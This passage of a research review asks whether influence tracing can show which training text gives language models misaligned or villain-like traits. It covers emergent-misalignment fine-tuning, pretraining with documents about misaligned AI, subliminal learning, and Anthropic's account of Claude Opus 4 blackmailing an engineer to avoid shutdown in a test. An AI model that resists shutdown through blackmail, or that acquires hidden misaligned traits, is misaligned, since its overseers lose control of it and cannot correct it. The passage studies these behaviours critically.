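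Before fine-tuning on these documents, Vetter and colleagues turned them into conversations. In one version, they had a model write a user prompt for each document and used the document as the answer, removing only web clutter. In another, GPT-4o-mini used each document as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B, with 1,000 examples per run except for the medical advice.

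| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice, 5,400 examples | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Top documents in their original wording | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic pairs based on the top documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 4.0% | Comparable |

The 4.6% was the highest rate any model reached with the human-written documents, and Vetter and colleagues don't count it as a success because a third of the answers were incoherent. The synthetic pairs worked better, even across models. Gemma 2 9B gave misaligned answers 10.8% of the time after training on pairs based on documents found using Gemma 3's feature.

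Vetter and colleagues attribute most of the synthetic pairs' effect to the content of the documents. That holds for Gemma 3, where random documents account for 4.0 of the 10.4 points. But for Gemma 2, trained on pairs based on its own documents, random documents account for 3.75 of the 6.25 points, more than half. So the pairs' format or machine-written style matters too. The experiment doesn't separate format from style, but a test with human-written questions and answers on the same themes would.

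### What the failed fine-tuning refutes

The experiment is good evidence that reading about villains is not enough to turn a finished assistant into one. It is much weaker evidence about where the villain features came from, because pretraining is very different from fine-tuning a finished assistant. In pretraining, a model has to learn how villains talk in order to predict the enormous number of texts that contain them. The assistant already has that ability when it is fine-tuned on another thousand villain pages, and predicting those pages does not require it to speak as a villain when a user asks for advice.

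Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning links a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role. A synthetic pair in which the assistant answers a question cruelly makes that link directly, while a fan page about a cruel wizard doesn't. This would explain why the synthetic pairs work and the original documents don't, but it is only an interpretation.

The link from the features to their sources is also uncertain, for two reasons. First, the developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so the million documents are a stand-in, and nobody knows which of them the models were trained on. Second, the ranking is correlational, and the model may have learned a villain feature from texts other than the ones that activate it most. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents strengthened the targeted feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the documents carry a relevant signal, but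 the models already had the feature before fine-tuning. To find out whether the documents helped form it, someone would have to add or remove them during pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford.

### Ranking fine-tuning examples and retraining

Influence scores are easier to test when the suspect data is a fine-tuning set, because retraining is feasible. Kowal and colleagues tested their concept queries this way, which measure influence on a direction in the activations such as "evil". They used four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned: bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions, and math solutions with mistakes. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model, and had a language model judge how evil its answers were.

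Removing the top-ranked examples reduced the trait in every setting, and concept queries separated the data better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples often made a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. For the insecure code data, a model trained on the full mixture had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and one trained on the selected part scored about ten times as high.

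Kowal and colleagues also derive two quicker scores from the concept query. If we ignore curvature, and assume that a change in activations on the training example carries over unchanged to the test prompt, the influence of an example on direction $v$ is $-v^\top \nabla_a L$. Training pushes the activations from those of the answer $y'$ that the model would have given by itself toward those of the training answer $y$. The score is therefore roughly

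$$v^\top\big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big].$$

Dropping the second term leaves $v^\top a(x,y)$, which measures only how strongly the model represents the training example as evil. On 1,000 examples, the full concept query took 1,170 seconds, the difference took 142, and the first term alone took 57.

The shortest version sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes, probably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil, but it did well when the training data resembled the test. On a real dataset of human-written conversations, it selected 5% of the data. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its evil score rose from 0.5 to 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full set.

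A harder test is to rank examples that are all bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong advice about cars, careers or education. For their query, they sampled ten answers $c_j$ to each test question $q$ and had another model give each one an alignment score $s_j$. In effect, the query was

$$f(\theta) = \sum_j (\bar{s} - s_j)\, \log p_\theta(c_j \mid q),$$

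where $\bar{s}$ is the average score for that question. The weights add up to zero, so a training example that makes all ten answers equally more likely gets no credit. This solves a problem with tracing open-ended replies, which usually come without a ready-made contrasting answer.

For the career advice, they then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained twelve times per condition, with different random seeds. They also tried WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

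| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

When Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the data, split by influence score, those trained on more influential tenths were generally more misaligned, with a gap of about 40 percentage points between the top and bottom tenths. Even training on only the least influential examples produced a misaligned model.

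Paulo and colleagues couldn't work out what the influential examples have in common. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlation was moderate. Selecting data by these ratings also changed the models less than selecting by influence did. Part of the difference may be how well an example teaches the narrow task, since models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice in the original field just under 80% of the time, down from about 95%.

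The ranking of documents also depends on the model. Influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between two training runs of the same model. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice and sometimes negative for careers and education. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data, scores from another model helped, but less than OLMo's own. An auditor who can't access a model and traces a similar open one instead would therefore probably get a partly different list.

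### When deleting the top examples changes little

Most of these successes involve data built to contain a bad half or a bad topic. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried the same approach on ordinary assistant training. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its public training set. They then chose seven behaviors that appeared after training, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they ranked the examples with several methods, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

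For every behavior except refusing harmful requests, removing the top-ranked examples was generally no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say it any less. Removing the bold markers from all the training text didn't make the model use bold in fewer answers. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems still showed most of the behaviors, some more weakly.

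Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits, and that nearly any training on assistant answers brings it out. If so, this is an extreme case of the problem of interchangeable documents, because no particular example is needed. Refusal seems to be different, since training on code alone didn't produce it but adding the top-ranked refusal examples back to the code did.

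Their explanation resembles the persona account of emergent misalignment, but they also mention that all the examples might instead teach the behaviors a little, too weakly to detect. Their setup was also small. They used 1% of the fine-tuning data and trained only a small set of added parameters. The starting model had already seen assistant-style conversations late in pretraining. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint, as we'd expect if the character had formed in between.

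To check their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and deleted half of the mixture.

| How they chose the 6,000 deletions | Finance examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletions | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
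| A language model that reads each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC hardly beat random deletion here, although it worked well for Paulo and colleagues. The studies used different queries, models and data, so it is hard to say why the results differ. The activation method, in the row below, deleted fewer finance examples than EK-FAC but left only half as much misalignment, which fits the finding that some bad examples do more harm than others. The simplest method worked best, which suggests that attribution adds little when someone can recognize the bad data by reading it.

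Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, argue that deleting influential examples may be the wrong way to test them. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples with the most influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four models, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But when they kept the questions and rewrote the answers so that the assistant declined, the models declined more often. The increase was larger than when they rewrote random examples in the same way. Rewriting the answers so that the assistant didn't decline made the models decline less often.

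They repeated the experiment for refusing harmful requests. On one set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, OLMo2-7B scored 0.79 with the original data and 0.78 after they deleted the examples that supposedly helped most. Rewriting those examples as refusals raised the score to 0.88, while rewriting random ones left it at 0.80. Rewriting the selected examples as compliant responses lowered the score to 0.33, and doing the same to random ones lowered it to 0.35, so the choice of examples mattered less in this direction, at least on these prompts.

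The rewriting result makes influence scores more useful to a developer who wants to change a behavior than the deletion results suggest. It is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know where a behavior came from. Because rewriting adds new content to the training data, it shows where new lessons have a large effect, but it doesn't show that the original text taught the behavior.

### Pretraining with text about AI added or removed

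If fine-tuning mostly brings out characters that a model already has, researchers can only find out where those characters came from by changing pretraining. Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. Each version took roughly 20,000 GPU-hours.

One version of the model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to filter out text about AI, including fictional machines like HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced with other documents from the corpus. The last two versions trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one version's data and well in the other's. They imitated research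 papers, news reports, science fiction and other genres.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, only one of them aligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and kept the other 1,503 separate to see whether the effects would carry over to them. The table shows how often each version of the model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

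| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out column is more relevant to implicit coverage because no synthetic document described those scenarios. The documents about well-behaved AI still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. After fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

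It is less clear whether stories of evil AI make models evil. Filtering out text about AI lowered the misaligned share, which is evidence that the natural text has some effect. But the filter removed all kinds of writing about AI, from films to safety research, so we can't tell which kind was responsible. Adding millions of documents about misaligned AI raised the share by only 6 points on matching scenarios and not at all on the others. After fine-tuning, that model was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

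Each question has two options, presented in both orders, so a model with no preference would choose the misaligned action half the time. Two of the models chose it 45% and 51% of the time, which is close to indifferent on average, although they may have strong preferences on particular questions. The models are also small, with one training run per version, and they were answering multiple-choice questions. A large model acting in the world could behave differently.

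Tice and colleagues also found that pretraining on documents about aligned AI did not protect the models from emergent misalignment after later fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. This result bears on persona features, and one possible reason for it is that the villains in the corpus are mostly human. Stories about good machines may improve a model's default idea of an AI assistant without removing the other characters that harmful fine-tuning can bring out.

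Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for traits, because a model can piece together a hostile character from many kinds of text but can't easily produce facts it never read. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers pretrained models without text relevant to biological weapons, then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of papers about them. The models improved, but still did noticeably worse on a test of the subject than models pretrained on unfiltered text.

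### What Anthropic says about Claude's blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic publicly blamed pretraining text for the behavior of a deployed model. In a fictional test the year before, Claude Opus 4 had often blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, 96% of the time according to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026). Anthropic had considered two explanations: post-training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or the behavior came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to suppress it. In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic says it now considers the second explanation largely responsible.

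Its evidence includes an experiment in which Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. The rate of misaligned actions fell only slightly before leveling off. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the alignment data consisted of chats in which the model didn't use tools, while in the blackmail test the model acts as an agent with tools.

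This is reasonable evidence that the alignment training left a gap. It is weaker evidence about where the behavior came from, because a run that focuses on alignment data can't rule out a contribution from the rest of post-training. It also doesn't identify any pretraining text. People blackmail each other in novels, news reports and court records, so a model could have learned the tactic without reading any stories about AI.

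Anthropic's public statements were more specific. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes a post in which the company said it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". In the technical version, quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model "most likely learned" the behavior this way. Some coverage dropped the hedge. Leistner's Euronews headline (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, presents the stories as the established cause. In October, Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had done the same, noting that this explanation was the researchers' preferred hypothesis.

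The experiment by Tice and colleagues partly supports the hypothesis, because filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices. But the filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the matching scenarios, and adding more stories about bad AI had little effect. A convincing test for Claude would be to pretrain a model without the suspected stories and check whether it still resorts to blackmail. Later Claude models score at or near zero on the blackmail test after changes to their training, but this is little evidence of where the behavior came from, because a developer can train a behavior away without knowing its source. Silicon Canals also points out that later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test.

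### Traits that leave nothing to read

In all these studies, someone could at least look at the data and guess how it was connected to the behavior. That isn't possible with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a behavioral trait from data that appears unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this effect, as Vetter and colleagues recount. In their best-known example, a "teacher" model that likes owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to like owls as well. Students also picked up misalignment from misaligned teachers. The effect largely disappears if the teacher and student start from different base models.

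A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change $d$, ending at $\theta_0 + d$. On prompts that ask for numbers, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$, where $J$ describes how the outputs change with the parameters. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

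$$s = \eta\, J^\top J\, d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d^\top s = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student therefore can't move away from the teacher in this step, and it moves toward the teacher whenever the trait has even a slight effect on the numbers. Part of that movement can include the liking for owls, although no owl appears in the data. If the models start from different parameters, their outputs no longer differ by $Jd$ and the argument fails.

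A gradient-based trace could in principle still find such data, because an influence score depends on how a document changes the parameters, not on what it means. But someone reading the trace would see a list of numbers and probably take it for an error, like the irrelevant documents that turn up in other traces. The language model that did best in Rosser and Lee's test would have the same problem, since it also judges examples by reading them. Only retraining without the numbers would show their effect.

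It isn't clear how often this happens outside experiments. Pretraining usually starts from new random parameters that aren't shared with the models that generated text on the web, so the effect may matter more when developers fine-tune a model on the outputs of a closely related one. But something similar could explain why Paulo and colleagues found no common theme in their most influential examples, and why the rankings changed from one model to the next, though noisy scores would also explain both.

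## Whether tracing can audit what pretraining covers

The studies so far traced particular behaviors, but a coverage audit has to describe a whole corpus. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to date. It maps the kinds of pretraining text that support OLMo 3 7B's reasoning about people and the kinds that support its performance on science questions.

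### A map of 576 kinds of text

OLMo 3 7B trained on a 6-trillion-token mix of 1.26 billion distinct documents, with the better ones repeated. Matlin and colleagues used automatic classifiers to sort 1.1 billion web pages and PDFs into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins, such as creative writing about literature or legal notices about health. The map leaves out the remaining 13% of the documents, which are code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles, because they don't fit a scheme designed for web pages. This is a significant gap for science and math questions, since code was prominent in the math traces of Ruis and colleagues.

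The bins vary enormously in size. The bin for academic writing about science and technology has 44 million documents, while the bin for documentation about social life has 436. Matlin and colleagues took 10,000 random documents from each bin, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.

They used four multiple-choice benchmarks as queries. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two are parts of MMLU, a large exam-style test, with one covering the social sciences and the other covering science and math. They scored every sampled document against every benchmark with TrackStar, using the pretrained model for the document gradients and the fine-tuned model for the query gradients.

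They considered single-document scores too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them. If benchmark $b$ has $n_b$ questions and bin $k$ has $n_k$ sampled documents, each document has a score for each question, and the influence of the bin is the average of all these scores:

$$I(b,k) = \frac{1}{n_b\, n_k} \sum_{\text{questions } q}\;\sum_{\text{documents } d} \text{score}(d,q).$$

If the errors in the scores are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the error 100 times smaller. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the documents in a bin share, for example because they are all long or have the same layout. Finally, the researchers rescaled the 576 averages for each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

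SocialIQA's scores across the bins correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three benchmarks, which correlated with each other at 0.53 to 0.86. (The paper also gives the second range as 0.76 to 0.86, but only the wider one is consistent with its other statistics.) The other three drew most on documentation, while SocialIQA drew more on customer support pages, FAQs and question-and-answer forums.

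Much of this contrast comes from one bin, customer support pages about literature, which are mostly short book-club questions and answers. It scored 16.0 for SocialIQA and below zero for the other benchmarks. The squares of the 576 scores add up to 576, and this bin contributes 256, or 44% of the variation in the SocialIQA map. Without it, SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks would rise to about 0.35 to 0.37, and SocialIQA would still differ most from the rest, but by less.

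A second finding depends even more on the book-club bin. Matlin and colleagues report that social and scientific tasks differ more when they require reasoning than when they require knowledge. Their evidence is that the largest difference for any topic is 0.91 for the reasoning pair and 0.63 for the knowledge pair. The 0.91 is the average for literature over 24 formats. The book-club bin scored 16.0 for SocialIQA and −1.92 for ARC-Challenge, so it accounts for 17.92/24, or about 0.75, of the 0.91. The next-largest difference for the reasoning pair is 0.67, hardly more than the knowledge pair's 0.63.

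The bin of book-club pages is also tiny, with about 34,000 documents. The map estimates how much a typical document of each kind helps, but an audit also requires the total effect of all documents of that kind. Academic writing about science has about 1,300 times as many documents, so if effects add up, it would match the book-club pages' total contribution with an average influence about 1/1,300 as large.

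### Testing the map by unlearning

Retraining OLMo 3 without each kind of text would have cost far too much, so Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which changes a finished model to make it worse at predicting chosen documents. Each update combines two gradients, one from the documents to forget and one from a varied set of documents to retain:

$$g = \frac{g_{\text{retain}}}{\lVert g_{\text{retain}} \rVert} - \frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}} \rVert}.$$

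A step against $g$ lowers the loss on the retained text and raises it on the text to forget. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps either from dominating. Training normally stops once the model predicts the forgotten documents as badly as the original model predicted scrambled versions of them.

The study's main test compared forgetting the 200 highest-scoring documents in a topic with forgetting 1,000 random documents from the same topic, according to its data page, *Capabilibara* (HCAI-Lab, 2026). The 24 topics and three random seeds give 72 pairs per benchmark. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), lists the median differences.

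| Benchmark | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting high-scoring documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and math | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The SocialIQA result is clear but small relative to the original model's score of 80.3%. On the two MMLU benchmarks there was little or no difference, and on ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage. The groups also differ in size, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

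More importantly, this test doesn't check the map. Matlin and colleagues averaged scores over bins because they didn't trust individual scores, but then used individual scores to choose which documents to make the model forget. The SocialIQA result suggests that those scores contain useful information within a topic, but it doesn't show that the bins with high averages matter more than the others.

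A smaller experiment came closer to testing the map. Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to remove each of the 24 topics from the model in turn, then tested it on ToMBench, a set of questions about what people think and mean. Unlearning text about social life lowered accuracy on questions about hints, faux pas and strange stories by 24.4 points more than a control did, or by 12.3 points on their preferred measure. Unlearning text about science had almost no effect. But social life ranked only in the middle of the 24 topics for influence, and across topics the correlation between influence and lost accuracy was about zero. Matlin and colleagues therefore rely on the unlearning result alone for ToMBench and don't claim that it agrees with the trace. They also caution that the model was already near the limit on several of these tasks.

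Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for removing text before training. A later position paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), points out that suppressed behavior can return after training on unrelated facts, which suggests that the model hadn't fully lost it. Unlearning can also damage knowledge close to the target. A model that has unlearned a kind of text may therefore behave quite differently from one that never read it.

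### What a complete map would cost

The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours on H200s or their equivalent. The corpus has about 222 times as many documents as the sample, so scaling the project up in proportion would take 8.2 million GPU-hours, or 343 days on a thousand GPUs.

This rough figure is probably much too high, because the 37,000 hours include sorting the documents by topic and format, which already covered the whole corpus, and the unlearning runs, which wouldn't grow with the corpus. At the GPU speed assumed in earlier examples, computing gradients once would take about 300 hours for the sample and about 62,000 hours for the roughly 2.1 trillion tokens in the 576 bins. The actual total would depend mainly on how much of the remaining work an auditor would have to repeat for every document.

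### Situations nobody thought to trace

The most basic objection to auditing by tracing is that a trace has to start from a behavior. Auditors who never imagine a user asking a model to consent to its own shutdown won't trace the model's answer. A coverage audit is supposed to find the situations they haven't imagined, so it can't start from a complete list of them.

An auditor could respond by tracing many varied questions, or by mapping regions of the corpus instead of single behaviors. Matlin and colleagues tried both, using the same map for about a dozen more social and moral tests. Documentation about politics had above-average influence on all twelve social tests they compared, with a mean score of 3.47. But it scored slightly higher, 3.57, on the science benchmarks they used as controls. The regions that looked most important for social questions were largely useful for any question,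 or perhaps scored well because of their length or format.

The bins are also much too broad for questions like the one about shutdown. Creative writing about literature is a single bin with 10.7 million documents, so stories about obedient robots, rebellious robots and no robots at all are averaged together. If some make a refusal more likely and others make it less likely, the average could be close to zero even though the subject is well covered. Dividing every bin into 100 smaller ones, each with 10,000 sampled documents, would require up to 576 million documents, almost half the corpus. Dividing only the bins that matter for a particular question would be more practical.

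Behavioral testing has the same weakness, because someone has to think of each test. Neither method can therefore provide a complete audit, and the objection is no reason to prefer testing over tracing. A map of the corpus could still help people find situations to test. Someone reading a bin of customer support pages, for example, might notice kinds of conflict that no alignment example addresses.

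### A ranking for every query

A trace ranks training text even when none of it supports the behavior. Rescaling the scores makes this worse because the bins then average zero for each benchmark, so some will always look supportive.

In the map, the book-club bin ranked first for both SocialIQA and a set of questions about justice from the ETHICS benchmark. OLMo 3 got 42.6% of the justice questions right, when guessing would get 50%. So the same bin can have the most influence both on a task the model does well and on one where it does worse than chance.

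Matlin and colleagues deal with this by checking that the model scores above chance before they treat a trace as evidence about an ability. This is sensible, but the evidence for the ability then comes from the behavioral test, and the trace only adds information about where the ability may have come from.

A trace would need a threshold that scores rarely pass when support is absent to show that coverage exists. Matlin and colleagues tested whether each bin's average influence differed from zero, but zero is too low a threshold. With 10,000 documents in most bins, even a tiny shared bias can be statistically significant, and they acknowledge that resampling documents would make almost any difference between benchmarks look significant. They also shuffled the benchmark labels within each bin. This is a good test of whether SocialIQA's map differs from the others, but two maps can differ without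 either showing coverage.

A better comparison would use queries that the corpus is known not to support. A researcher could pretrain a small model on a corpus with no text about some subject, write 100 questions about that subject, and record the highest score any document gets for each question. If only five of the 100 questions have a highest score above 0.2, a highest score of 0.3 for a new question would be some evidence that the corpus supports it. The questions would have to match the new one in length, style and how confidently the model answers. The comparison would also work better with ordinary influence scores than with TrackStar's, which don't measure the size of an effect.

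It would be easier to compare the questions the model gets right with those it gets wrong. For SocialIQA, the book-club bin scored 17.6 on right answers and 4.5 on wrong ones, so it is at least associated with correct answers. But the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty or wording.

Even with a good threshold, tracing could only support claims that coverage exists. Redundant documents can each score close to zero, so a low score is consistent with both excellent coverage and no coverage.

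### Rare text and closed corpora

Sampling adds another reason why a document might not appear in a trace. A random sample of 5.68 million documents would contain about 0.45% of the corpus. If 100 documents are relevant to some behavior, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

$$(1 - 0.0045)^{100} \approx 0.64.$$

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the corpus would need to contain about 665 relevant documents.

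Matlin and colleagues sampled by bin, so the chance depends on which bins the documents are in. The table assumes all 100 are in the same bin.

| Sample | Documents to sample from | Share sampled | Chance of missing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the corpus | 1.26 billion | 0.45% | 64% |
| Academic writing about science | 44.4 million | 0.02% | 98% |
| Creative writing about literature | 10.7 million | 0.09% | 91% |
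| Customer support about literature | 34,000 | 29% | Almost 0 |

Sampling equally from every bin therefore covers unusual kinds of page well but rare subjects in common kinds of page poorly. A hundred stories about a machine accepting shutdown would probably be poorly covered, because they are a common kind of page on a rare subject.

Defenders of sampling usually argue that large models rarely depend on a few documents. This is plausible for common skills like subtraction, but the behaviors that worry safety researchers may be less common. An auditor can also search the whole corpus for relevant terms and add the results to the sample, or pay to index the whole corpus.

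Using tracing to audit what pretraining covers requires access to the corpus, which the developers of most leading models don't publish. Published weights alone are not enough. *LUMOS* (2026), which compares how models answer questions that do and don't appear in their training data, uses OLMo 2 because the analysis requires full access to both the corpus and the model's internals.

Tracing a similar open model is a poor substitute for tracing the model itself, given the differences between models that Paulo and colleagues found. It would be better for developers to trace their own models and let independent auditors check the work. Developers could publish averages for each kind of text without releasing the documents, though Matlin and colleagues warn that such maps could help someone plant harmful text where it would have the most effect. Averages also limit what other researchers can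 check. With OLMo 3, they can repeat the analysis without the book-club bin or with different categories, because HCAI-Lab lists the scores of individual documents among its public data.

### From text to behavior

An influence score measures how much a document contributes to a behavior, but not how the model generalized from it. Suppose a model was trained on many stories in which loyal servants obey an order to leave. It might learn that servants obey their masters, that people in stories accept farewells, or that orders are usually followed by agreement. Each would make the model more likely to accept a shutdown request, but they would lead to different behavior if the request came from a stranger.

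The score does depend to some extent on the model's inductive bias, because the gradients and the curvature come from the trained network. It estimates what this particular model would do if trained on a little more of the text. Traces for several variants of the request could also help distinguish the three lessons. If stories about masters and servants influenced the model's answer to its owner but not its answer to a stranger, that would be evidence for the first lesson.

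A score calculated at the end of training can't show how the model came to learn one lesson rather than another. Matlin and colleagues say that a claim about how data shapes a model's computation needs a separately tested account linking the data, the model's internal representations and its behavior. They cite an experiment in which changing selected data during pretraining changed both when certain attention heads appeared and the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Nobody has a comparable account of a complex trait like willingness to accept shutdown. Subliminal learning also shows that the text responsible for a trait may have no visible connection to it.

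### Explanation, steering and diagnosis

These objections matter less for some uses of attribution than for a coverage audit. Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should mainly help developers decide what to train on next. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it came from. But if a researcher can identify what the best documents have in common, developers can look for that property in new text without computing more influence scores.

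A document's past contribution to training can differ from its future value. A page that taught a model basic grammar may have been very important early in training and useless later. The most influential documents in a trace are therefore not necessarily the kind a developer should add more of.

An experiment by Coalson and colleagues, which traced toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model, shows that this approach is promising but takes a lot of work. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed up toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text.

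Coalson and colleagues then subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic text and penalized only the 2% of tokens in the most toxic clusters during pretraining. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters. But the larger models trained on the same text, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would find toxic passages in a new corpus, or that it would beat a simple classifier after accounting for the computation tracing requires.

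Matlin and colleagues present no new experiments, but they propose a test that could prove them wrong. Researchers would use attribution to find a useful property in one corpus, then select training text from another corpus by that property. Developers using simpler methods would get the same total budget and could use what they saved by not tracing for more training. If attribution doesn't lead to better models, their position is wrong. The test is fair, and the simpler methods may well win. Tice and colleagues, for example, greatly reduced misaligned choices by writing documents about well-behaved AI, without tracing anything.

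Other researchers want to use attribution mainly to diagnose bad behavior. Suppose a model denies a well-documented massacre. It may have absorbed propaganda, copied the euphemisms of news reports, or made up an answer because it had read very little about the event. In the first two cases, a trace should rank recognizable documents near the top, and each case suggests a different change to the training data. In the third, the top documents should have no clear connection to the answer, which an auditor can't easily distinguish from a failed trace.

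Diagnosis starts after someone has seen the behavior, so it avoids the problem of unimagined situations. It also doesn't need a complete search, because one convincing set of documents is enough to justify a removal experiment. A coverage audit, however, has to make claims about situations where nobody has yet seen the model fail, and some of its most important claims would be that the pretraining data lacks supporting documents.

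### Which audit claims a trace can support

The table lists claims that an auditor with access to the corpus might make, starting with those a trace can support now.

| Claim | What a trace can contribute now | Cheaper or stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reply repeats text from the corpus | Can support it, but isn't necessary | Exact-match search, within seconds |
| More weight on these documents would make the reply more likely | An estimate | A few training steps on the documents |
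| Two abilities draw on different kinds of text | Moderate evidence, if several methods agree | Removing each kind of text and testing both abilities |
| This kind of text caused the behavior | Candidates for an experiment | Pretraining smaller models without the text, with random removals for comparison |
| Pretraining covers this situation | Little without a tested threshold | Testing the pretrained model before fine-tuning |
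| Pretraining does not cover this situation | Almost nothing | Testing the pretrained model with many wordings, then removing related text |
| The model will behave well in situations nobody has listed | Nothing | No conclusive test; varied behavioral tests give partial evidence |

Behavioral testing checks the two claims about coverage more directly than tracing does, and it takes less compute. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations to answer all the scenarios that Tice and colleagues used, in both orders, if each prompt has 500 tokens. That would take the GPU from the earlier examples about two and a half minutes, compared with 37,000 hours for the OLMo 3 project. Writing good scenarios would take much longer than running them.

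But a test result can be ambiguous without some knowledge of the training data. A pretrained model that chooses the aligned action half the time may have learned nothing relevant, or it may have learned from two large groups of stories that favor opposite actions. Fine-tuning might affect the model very differently in each case. An auditor could check whether the model answers each scenario the same way when the wording changes, since consistent answers would suggest that it has learned something. The auditor could then use tracing to look for the two groups of stories, and pretrain a small model without one of them to test whether this changes how often it chooses the aligned action.
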